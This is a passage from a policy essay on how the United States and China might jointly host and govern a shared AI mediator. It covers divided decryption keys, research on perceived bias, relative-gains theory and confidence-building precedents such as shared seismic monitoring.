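Switzerland looks like the strongest candidate to host the system. Its universities built Apertus, an openly documented language model, so it has engineers who could run and examine a large system. American and Chinese officials also held their first government talks on AI in Geneva, in May 2024. But the computer that trained Apertus uses chips from Nvidia, an American company, and Beijing would have good reason to bring up Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned.

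Singapore has comparable skills and has hosted delicate meetings, including the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. Its national AI programme has already built on a Chinese model. Beijing might worry more about the country's military ties to the United States, and about the American cloud companies that run many of Singapore's data centres.

In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Wiaterek argues that the Vatican has moral standing and no ambition to lead in AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, has said that the church is better placed than the US government to give moral leadership on the technology. Wiaterek concedes that the Vatican has no formal diplomatic ties with China and no power to enforce anything. Its recognition of Taiwan is a bigger obstacle in Beijing. Wiaterek's more modest idea, regular meetings of American and Chinese scientists at the Pontifical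 Academy of Sciences, seems a better fit. The academy could help choose a custodian's technical staff without operating any computers itself.

The closest model for a UN body is the International AI Agency that Belfield proposes. Like the IAEA, it would share the benefits of the technology and check that countries followed safety rules. Countries that refused could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would start from a network of safety institutes in allied countries, which would probably not reassure China. The American government told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A small office that looked after one system for one treaty would be much easier to accept than an agency with authority over the whole industry.

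China already has a candidate in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to create in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement describes the organization as independent, and names Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders but not the United States. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. The United States would probably see it as the other side's institution, much as the Soviet Union saw CERN in the 1950s. It might still suit disputes between two of its members.

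The United States and China could combine some of these options, as the fuel bank does. A small treaty organisation could own the machines, Switzerland could provide the building, and engineers from both rivals could have the right to visit at any time. The organisation would need its own staff and several years of funding in advance, so that neither government could disable it by withdrawing staff or money after an unwelcome finding.

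### Dividing the keys

Whichever host they choose, the two governments would not have to trust it with everything. They could encrypt the model's weights and split the key among Washington, Beijing and the host, so that a machine could load the model only after receiving enough parts of the key.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of the three parts open the lock. Suppose the key is 42. Someone picks a random slope, say 17, and draws a straight line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by 17 at each step. After one, two and three steps, the heights are 59, 76 and 93, and each party gets one of these points. Any two points are enough to work out the line and its starting height, but a single point could lie on a line from any starting height. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so that one part reveals nothing about the key.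 Both governments would have to watch the machine that creates the key, or split that step too.

Requiring all three parts of the key would give each rival a veto. Suppose that in a crisis each rival has a 10% chance of withholding its part and the host has a 2% chance, all independently. The model would then start 79% of the time if all three parts were required, 98.6% if any two were enough, and 98% if the host held the whole key.

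However, the two-part rule does not protect against another Crypto AG. If there is a 5% chance that one rival secretly controls the host, there is a 5% chance that that rival holds two parts and can act without the other's consent. The governments could therefore set different rules for running the model and for updating it. Any two parties could start the agreed version, so that neither rival could block a finding by itself, but all three would have to sign an update. A rival that secretly controlled the host could then run the agreed version, but could not install a new one.

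The rule for opening the logs is harder to choose. If all three parties must agree, a state that has tampered with the system can refuse. If two are enough, a state that controls the host can read its rival's questions. One compromise is for all three parties to keep fingerprints of every entry, which would expose any deletion, and to agree in advance that if a state refuses to open a disputed entry, the finding that depends on it will be decided against that state.

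Divided keys protect the weights only while they are encrypted. Once a machine has combined the parts of the key and loaded the model, whoever controls that machine could copy the weights or read the evidence. If the weights are already public, copying them matters less, but each side's evidence would still be at risk, so both governments would want their own guards in the room.

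## Whether opposed groups accept an AI mediator as fair

A shared AI kept under divided keys could treat both countries alike and still look biased to each of them. Tests can measure whether a system is even-handed, but people's perception of it also depends on what they already believe and whose name it carries. A government that wrongly thinks the system is biased will reject its findings. Two results from psychology that predate today's language models suggest this could happen often.

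### Why both sides see bias in the same report

In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and asked how the programmes had treated Israel. The average answers were:

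| Question | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Partisans on each side thought the news favoured the other, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues found that this happened both because partisans compared the news with what they believed to be the truth and because they disagreed about what the programmes had contained. Suppose a balanced report scores 5 on a nine-point scale, but one side thinks an accurate report would score 8 and the other thinks it would score 2. Both sides would see three points of bias, or four if each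 also remembered the report as one point more hostile than it was.

Lee Ross, one of the researchers, later told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black, another thinks it is white, and a third calls it grey, the first two "will both think that person is biased." Similarly, if an AI system answered that it could not tell whether a missile silo was full, an American official who was sure it was full and a Chinese official who was sure it was empty could both take that answer as proof that the system was biased against them.

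Complaints from both sides are therefore weak evidence of whether a mediator is neutral. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness, so the coverage they studied may have leaned one way. People also seem to need strong feelings about an issue before they see coverage as biased against their side. The same researchers did not find this effect when they asked people about coverage of the 1980 American election after it was over, when few respondents still cared much. A shared AI that translated shipping notices might avoid being seen as biased, but one that ruled on an incident near Taiwan probably would not.

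People accuse openly partisan sources of bias less often than sources that present both sides. This is one argument for giving each state its own AI, since nobody would expect either system to be neutral.

### How a proposal loses value with its author's name

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when they believed it came from the Palestinians than when they believed it came from their own government. In a second study, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not.

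Reactive devaluation, the habit of discounting a proposal because a rival offered it, is partly reasonable. If a state can't tell what a clause is worth, its rival's eagerness to offer it is a reason for caution. But it is a mistake to discount a clause for that reason when the state can judge its value for itself.

Mediators have long presented one side's idea as their own so that the other side won't discount it because of its source. An AI could do the same, and if it mixed ideas from both sides, neither could easily tell whose they were. But this works only if each side would accept a proposal more readily from the AI than from its rival. Beijing might discount a proposal from an American-built system almost as heavily as one from the State Department.

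Who makes an argument does not always matter so much. In an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* tested whether reading a counterargument made them more open to other views. It found no significant difference between arguments from their own party and arguments from the other one, but evidence and a respectful tone did help.

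### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator had encouraging results. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The whole project involved 5,734 people in Britain. In a typical session, five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system returned the statement that won a simulated election based on these predictions. The participants criticised it in private, and the system then revised it.

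To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference in how fairly the machine and the human mediators summarised the group's views.

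The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question. This difference grew by about eight points on average after the AI-mediated discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

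Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so the result did not depend on hiding the AI's role. But the human mediators were not professionals, and no participant stood to lose territory or missiles. The discussions about Brexit, on which British opinion was more entrenched, produced no change. A treaty also has to specify what each side gets, while a group statement can succeed by describing a disagreement fairly.

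### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that came closer to real diplomacy. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 peacebuilders proposed and discussed statements online. Some were Jewish or Palestinian citizens of Israel, and others were Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. Software ranked the statements by their appeal to both sides, and a language model turned the highest-ranked ones into joint declarations. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the final declarations, which included demands to world leaders.

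That figure is striking for such a time, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the project had no comparison group without AI. Human experts also reviewed the model's drafts before the final vote. The project therefore shows that people on two sides of a war can accept text that an AI helped to write, but not how they would react to an AI working alone or how the wider public would react.

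### Whether the label "AI" helps

Several experiments have kept the words of a message the same and changed only its supposed author. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes four by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, with 2,061 participants in all. Each participant read a message arguing against their view on a policy, believing that either an AI or a person had written it. Those who thought it came from an AI were more willing to listen and to share the argument, and felt less hostile towards the other side. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

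*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports the opposite. In that experiment, people discussed a conspiracy belief with a chatbot, which some of them believed was human. Those who knew it was an AI rated it as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. This means the average person who believed it was human gave it a higher neutrality rating than roughly 70% of those who knew it was an AI.

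The difference between political arguments and health information may depend on whom people compare the AI with. Someone reading a political argument against their own view may imagine its human author as an opponent, and an AI seems impartial by comparison. A person offering health information has no obvious side. If this explanation is right, an AI mediator would seem fairer than the rival's diplomats, but perhaps not fairer than a neutral mediator such as a Vatican cardinal.

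People also treat AI differently when they bargain with it directly. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced both offered an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. This matters more for two national AIs negotiating for their governments than for a mediator, which takes no share for itself. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, people gave more to a partner, human or AI, who had made the same guess as they had about a picture of dots. An AI mediator may likewise seem fairer to the side it last agreed with.

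### When people suspect the maker

A shared AI would carry the name of a company and a country as well as the label "AI". Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall removed the companies' names to see how people judged the answers alone, collecting 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans who compared answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school adds that people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

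In the hostile media effect, by contrast, the two sides saw opposite biases. Hiding the makers' names may have helped, and so may asking people to compare two answers instead of judging one against their idea of the truth. If American and Chinese analysts rated anonymous answers in the same way and agreed on which ones were slanted, engineers would know what to fix.

A simple instruction to be neutral made models' answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans. But Salnikov and colleagues found that a similar instruction barely changed which country's account of history a model chose. The tests covered different subjects, but it may be easier to make a model sound neutral than to remove its bias.

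It can also be hard for an AI mediator to sound neutral. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), an AI replaced loaded words in left-leaning news articles. Conservative readers did not see less bias in the edited articles, although AI simulations of such readers had suggested they would. How an argument is framed may matter more to people than its wording. Governments should therefore test a mediator's drafts on real officials from both countries, since an AI simulation of a Chinese diplomat could be just as misleading.

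*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes another experiment, with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that rent control brings benefits most economists doubt. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

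Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the belief firmly, the warning reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read the warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more.

Both sceptics and supporters of shared AI could use this result. Sceptics could point out that a warning made up of a few sentences and a photograph weakened the same model's influence on the same kinds of question, and that a rival's AI would face much harsher warnings. Supporters could reply that nearly three-quarters of the effect survived. But most participants had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics beforehand, whereas officials in Washington and Beijing already have firm views about each other's technology.

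### What changes when governments judge

Governments know more than the people in these experiments, and this may make them more likely to see a mediator as biased. In the Beirut study, students on both sides who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side (the correlations were 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab ones). People who know a subject well can think of more facts that a report left out. A foreign ministry's China specialists could find more to object to in an AI's draft than a newcomer would. Officials who have seen secret intelligence that the AI never received may think even a sound finding is incomplete.

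Governments may also complain about a mediator they privately think is fair, because complaining might get them better terms from a system meant to keep both sides negotiating. Beijing's public complaints would then be a poor guide to how much it trusted the system. Whether it used the findings to plan its forces would be better evidence.

Governments can run tests that ordinary citizens can't. Each could ask a team of analysts to score a hundred findings for fairness without telling them whether an American AI system, a Chinese one or a person wrote each finding. A second team would score the same findings with the sources named. If the second team gave the American system much lower scores than the first did, the name would be the cause. If both teams scored it equally low, the fault would more likely be in the findings. Officials might still act on the name, but their leaders would know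 they were doing so.

### Defending a deal at home

A leader who trusts the AI still has to persuade other people. *The Relevance of Reconciliation Actions* (2002) partly blames Ehud Barak's failure to involve other politicians and Israeli voters for the collapse of his governing coalition before the 2000 Camp David talks. *Failed Securitzation and the al Aqsa Intifada* argues that accounts of the Oslo peace process largely overlook how domestic opposition helped undo it. *Determinants of Reconciliation and Compromise Among Israelis and Palestinians* (Shamir and Shikaki, 2002) also stresses public opinion, using surveys of both peoples after Camp David.

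Using an AI makes a deal easy for domestic critics to attack. If 56% of voters supported a deal and one in seven of those supporters turned against it when they learned that the rival's AI had drafted it, support would fall to 48%. The leader might also lose support, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they would still have to explain to officials, generals and a nationalist public why an American AI had been right about Chinese missiles.

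An AI's involvement should damage public support for a deal least when a leader can defend the deal without appealing to the AI's authority. "The inspectors opened the silo and it was empty" is a better answer to critics than "the system rated it 80% likely to be empty". Before signing, leaders could measure the damage by showing the same terms to two samples of the public and mentioning the AI to only one.

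### Persuasion as a reason for suspicion

A persuasive AI is more useful as a mediator but also more dangerous if it is corrupt. In the Stanford experiments, people were more open to an argument when it was labeled as coming from AI, and Tormala warns that this could help false claims as much as true ones. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After AI-mediated discussions in separate groups, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements had caused such shifts, but a government whose own negotiators had shifted that much would want to check for slant itself.

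A government might also warn its negotiators in advance that the mediator was biased, whether or not it believed this. For example, one delegation might want a demilitarised zone of 70 kilometres and the other a zone of 40. Suppose an honest AI's arguments would move a trusting delegation 10 kilometres towards the other's position, but would move a delegation that had heard such a warning 28% less, or 7.2 kilometres. If both trust the AI, they move to 60 and 50 and settle on the midpoint, 55. If only the delegation that wants 40 has been warned, the midpoint is 53.6, which is closer to what that delegation wanted. If both have been warned, the midpoint is 55 again, but their positions after mediation are 15.6 kilometres apart instead of 10.

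The size of this effect is a guess, because DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how people gave up factual mistakes rather than bargaining positions. But the incentive exists even if the mediator is honest. The two governments could reduce it by limiting the AI to short written proposals that both capitals receive at the same time. Officials who had never talked to the system could then decide whether to accept them.

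## Fear that the rival will gain more

Officials in Beijing might be convinced that a shared AI was accurate, fair and loyal to nobody, and still reject it because Washington would gain more from it. The sceptic's argument doesn't cover this case, because that argument is about what the system might secretly do. Audits don't remove the fear that the rival will gain more, and may even make it worse, since a system that both sides know to be good is also worth more to the rival.

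Scholars call this the problem of relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Kenneth Waltz was a leading realist, one of the scholars who think states must protect themselves because no world government will. He argued that insecure states considering cooperation have to ask "Who will gain more?" because a state that gains twice as much as the other may use the surplus to damage or destroy its partner.

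### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, develops Waltz's point. Grieco doesn't assume that every state wants to get ahead, only that every state fears falling behind. The value that a state places on a deal is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is the rival's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. It should accept if *U* is above zero.

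Suppose a shared AI would give China a gain (*V*) of 10 and the United States a gain (*W*) of 14, and *k* is the weight China puts on the gap of 4. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 6 to China, which accepts. If *k* is 2.5, the deal is worth nothing to China. If *k* is 3, it is worth −2, so China would give up a gain of 10 to stop the United States from gaining 14. China refuses when *k* is above *V* / (*W* − *V*). If the United States gained only 11, that threshold would rise from 2.5 to 10.

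In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) finds two faults in Grieco's argument. Grieco's prose suggests that a state will refuse any deal that gives its partner more, but his formula often allows such deals. If *k* is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 still has a positive utility of 0.5. The second fault, which matters more for a shared AI, is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance.

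*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar measure in its model of the AI race. It defines a country's security as the country's own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". In the model, each country neglects safety because pausing to work on it would let the other pull ahead. If the coefficient were 1, a shared AI that helped both countries equally would make neither more secure.

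### Two powers or many

Nobody can measure a government's *k*, so much of the debate has been about what raises or lowers it. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when more states are involved. If there are only two states, the one that gains less falls behind its only rival. But in a group of five, a state that gains 10 while its partner gains 14 ends up 4 further behind that partner and 10 further ahead of each of the three states that stayed out.

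This is a problem for a system shared by the United States and China, which have no comparable third competitor in AI. Lieshout adds that states become more sensitive to gaps as their power becomes more equal, so China's progress in AI may make both governments harder to satisfy.

In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) disputes Snidal's result, partly because states may care about percentages instead of absolute amounts. The distinction matters even with two states. If American AI capability stood at 200 and Chinese at 100, gains of 14 and 10 would raise them by 7% and 10%. The American lead would grow from 100 to 104, but American capability would no longer be twice China's. China could truthfully complain that the United States had gained more in absolute terms, and the United States that China had gained more in percentage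 terms.

Snidal also finds that relative gains do much less damage when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and racing alone only 2. The rival gets 0 when a state races alone, so under Grieco's formula racing alone is worth 2 + 2*k*, which exceeds 10 only if *k* is above 4. Only a strong fear of falling behind would make cheating attractive. A shared AI for reading silo images offers a much smaller common benefit, so a weaker fear could spoil it.

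### When a gain can be turned into force

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to a fixed preference. If a state can attack without heavy losses, it can use a larger gain now to win a war later. If war would ruin both sides, a gap in gains is much less threatening and cooperation becomes easier. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes that a state's sensitivity to relative gains, *k*, should be explained rather than assumed. On this view, a government's *k* varies by issue and will be low for medical research and high for missile guidance.

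The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so by Powell's reasoning most gaps should not worry them much. AI might be an exception if it could disable a rival's nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman think that would take a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a small lead in AI could compound, and that governments may fear for their survival even if no such decisive advantage is possible. If a shared system sped up American AI research by 14% a year and Chinese research by 10%, the United States would be less than 4% ahead after one year and 43% ahead after ten.

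Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons to worry about gaps in gains. He also accused Snidal of assuming the realist argument away, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Grieco's point about Powell seems right for AI, because a country whose companies dominate the world's AI market could extract concessions from others without threatening force.

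### Why equal access does not mean equal benefit

Two governments could have identical accounts on the same system and get very different value from it. Suppose it helps both protect their power grids by giving each the same list of 100 possible weaknesses in a control computer they both use.

Each government still has to find out which weaknesses on the list are real, using its own models and its own records of past faults. If American models are better at this, the United States might confirm 14 weaknesses in the first week and China 10. How quickly each side then repairs them depends on how many engineers it can spare. The side that finishes first also knows which weaknesses the other has probably not repaired yet, and could exploit them.

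The questions a state asks can reveal as much as the answers it gets. If both sides can see the log and Chinese engineers keep asking about one model of transformer, American analysts may guess that China relies on it. The side with more analysts and better software will learn more from the same log.

The stronger side doesn't always gain more, though. If the United States could already read 90% of difficult silo images correctly and China 80%, a shared system that read 95% correctly would add 5 percentage points for the United States and 15 for China. A shared AI narrows the gap when it provides something the weaker side lacks, and widens it when users need strong private models to exploit the answers. The United States has more reason to fear the first kind of system, and China the second.

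Both governments could also refuse an even deal. Each might stand to gain 12 but believe that it would gain 10 and its rival 14. If both had a *k* of 3, both would then refuse.

### Avoiding a loss and building power

How much a gap matters depends on what the larger share could be used for.

| What the AI advises on | What both sides gain | How one side could use a larger gain against the other |
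|---|---|---|
| Whether a missile warning is a false alarm | Neither launches by mistake | Hardly at all |
| Whether a silo is full | Less guesswork in planning their forces | By learning which disguises fool the system |
| How to protect power grids | Fewer blackouts | By attacking weaknesses the other has not repaired |
| How to build better AI models | Faster research | By building stronger weapons and widening its lead |

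Advice that prevents accidental war is the easiest to share. It might again be worth 10 to China and 14 to the United States, perhaps because Americans think they have more to lose. The gap is still 4, but it consists of losses the United States avoids, and avoiding them does little to help it coerce China. With a *k* of 0.1, the deal is worth 9.6 to China. Lieshout's point about alternatives applies here too, since refusing the advice would leave both countries in more danger.

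Rival governments seem to treat shared risks separately from their competition. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Even advice on avoiding accidental escalation can favour one side, because some states use the risk of an accident as leverage. If American ships keep their distance from the Chinese coast partly because a collision could escalate, they might come closer once an AI made escalation less likely. China would face less risk of an unwanted war but would lose a deterrent.

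### How Washington and Beijing weigh cooperation against advantage

American policy since 2025 has openly treated AI as a contest. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Xiao says both governments judge proposals by whether they help the other side, which is close to Waltz's question. The gains of private companies count too. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes a 2025 study which found that Chinese military researchers writing about Google DeepMind saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

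The American and Chinese governments have both turned down gains from the trade in AI chips. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July Washington reversed the decision. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the best chips. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors and discouraged companies from buying the H20, although many of them wanted it. In December Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200.

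These decisions fit Grieco's account, but other motives also played a part. Beijing's worry about backdoors is ordinary distrust, and its wish to support Chinese chipmakers is partly about jobs and profits. Washington's reversals suggest that its sensitivity to China's gains can change within months. Chips are also close to the worst case for sharing, because a buyer can use them to build almost any kind of AI. A government that refuses to sell them might still share a system that only identifies false alarms.

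### Restricting the questions and timing the answers

The simplest remedy is to let the system answer only questions that both governments have approved. They could then exclude anything that builds power, such as advice on training better models. But a government reveals what worries it when it proposes a question. Secure computation could help by letting each side submit a secret list. If each list had 50 questions and 12 appeared on both, the system could answer those 12 without revealing the other 38 on either list. It would not answer useful questions that only one government had thought of.

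Both governments could also receive every answer at the same moment, but one might still be able to act on it sooner. Suppose the AI finds weaknesses in both countries' power grids. If one country can repair its grid in a day and the other needs five, the faster one has four days in which only its rival is exposed. The two governments could promise not to exploit the weaknesses, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping the promise. Changing how much weight the AI gives each side's interests would change its advice but not each country's ability to act on it.

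### Paying the side that gains less

In theory, side payments solve the problem completely. If the United States gains 14 and China 10, a transfer of 2 to China leaves each with 12. With no gap between them, the deal is worth 12 to both however high *k* is. Even a small payment helps a lot, because it raises one side's gain while lowering the other's. With a *k* of 3, a transfer of 0.5 raises the deal's value to China from −2 to 1.5.

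States have made such payments. Grieco cites the subsidies that helped bring Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to attract Norway to a proposed economic union that was never formed. These were friendly countries dividing economic gains, and they had little reason to fear that their partners would use the money against them.

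Two governments sharing an AI would first have to agree on which was gaining more. Neither can observe the other's benefit, and each would do better by understating its own. They would also need a form of compensation that closed the gap. Money may not make up for a military disadvantage, and *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that sums that are very large today could seem trivial if AI brings enormous economic growth. Giving the weaker side more computing power would be a more direct remedy, but Washington's export controls are meant to prevent that. Training the weaker side's analysts to use the system would be easier to accept.

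Washington has tried charging for chip sales that benefit China. It agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and Trump set the share for the H200 at 25%. But Nvidia is an American company paying its own government, so the payments do little to change the balance between the two countries.

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* points out that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms at the start. Two governments setting up a permanent shared AI could spend years arguing over access and compensation. A one-year trial on a single task would give them less to argue about, and a government that found its rival gaining too much could decline to renew it.

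## Starting with low-stakes joint use between the United States and China

A one-year trial on a single task is a confidence-building measure, a limited, low-risk joint step that shows intentions and creates habits of cooperation. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A government that saw tanks moving could then check whether to expect them, although the announcements didn't prevent any exercise or reveal any war plan. If a neighbour failed to announce an exercise, the other states lost little and learned something about that neighbour. In 1986 the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse.

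Such measures give officials shared procedures, like a standard form and a known person to call, that are useful whatever the two sides think of each other. It is less clear how much small steps reveal about intentions.

### What good conduct in small matters shows

A state that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to behave well when they are low. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington would exploit a shared AI in a crisis. The two countries spend a year using the AI to translate shipping notices, where cheating would gain Washington almost nothing. An honest government might get through the year without a suspicious error 95% of the time, and one that would exploit the AI in a crisis might do so 90% of the time. After a clean year, Beijing's estimate should fall only from 30% to 29%.

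If cheating were so tempting that only 20% of exploitative governments would resist it, a year without cheating would cut the estimated chance that the other government is exploitative to about 8%. Kydd makes a similar point about the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 decision to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops was convincing because a government planning to attack would not have made it.

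A trial has to be small enough that failure does little harm, but cheating has to be tempting enough that the trial reveals something about each side's intentions. Rivals can also use trials to learn whether their experts can agree on what an instrument shows, as American and Soviet scientists did with seismometers, which record ground movement.

### How rivals came to share seismometers

In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, but it pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes towards some seismic stations and pulls away from others. After seven weeks, the experts jointly recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land posts, some on Soviet and American territory, and about ten ships.

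The agreement soon ran into trouble. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, and American explosions that autumn produced weaker signals than they had expected, so more earthquakes would look like possible tests. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators suspected an excuse to demand more inspections. The same year Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large cavity could make its signal 300 times weaker. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

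Scientists from both blocs then worked on the smaller problem of sharing seismic data. From 1976 a group in Geneva developed common formats and exchange methods for the data, and in 1984 it tried them out around the world. Governments could take part without agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' nuclear test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site. The Soviet Union had paused its tests the year before, so it exposed little by letting them in. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

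The stations still collected useful data on earthquakes, background noise and chemical explosions of known size, and confirmed that the hard rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves very well. A Soviet explosion could therefore look about three times as powerful in distant recordings as an identical one in Nevada. This mattered because the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit, a dispute that the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped to settle.

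A third worldwide trial, which began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington, became the model for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The planned network has 337 facilities, 170 of them seismic stations, and an International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty is not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

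### Why both sides accepted the same instruments

Neither side had to rely on any one station, because seismic waves cross borders and a state that altered one station's recordings would have to explain why they didn't match those from the stations around it. The stations also revealed little except tremors, whereas Moscow had long regarded travelling inspectors as spies.

The Vienna centre sends governments the data and lists of events, but leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A government could therefore accept the instruments without promising to accept a verdict. But this arrangement can leave disputes unresolved. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion. China denied it. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that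 time, but it can reliably detect only blasts equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so its data could not settle an accusation about a smaller one.

Politics mattered at least as much as the design. The treaty came 38 years after the Geneva meeting, and progress was fastest after Gorbachev decided that a test ban was in the Soviet interest. Because of the earlier technical work, scientists had a method ready when their governments wanted one.

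A language model is more like the analyst who reads a seismic recording than the seismometer that makes it. The closest equivalent to a shared seismic station would be an AI that sorts evidence both countries already have. Either country could then check its work against the original evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

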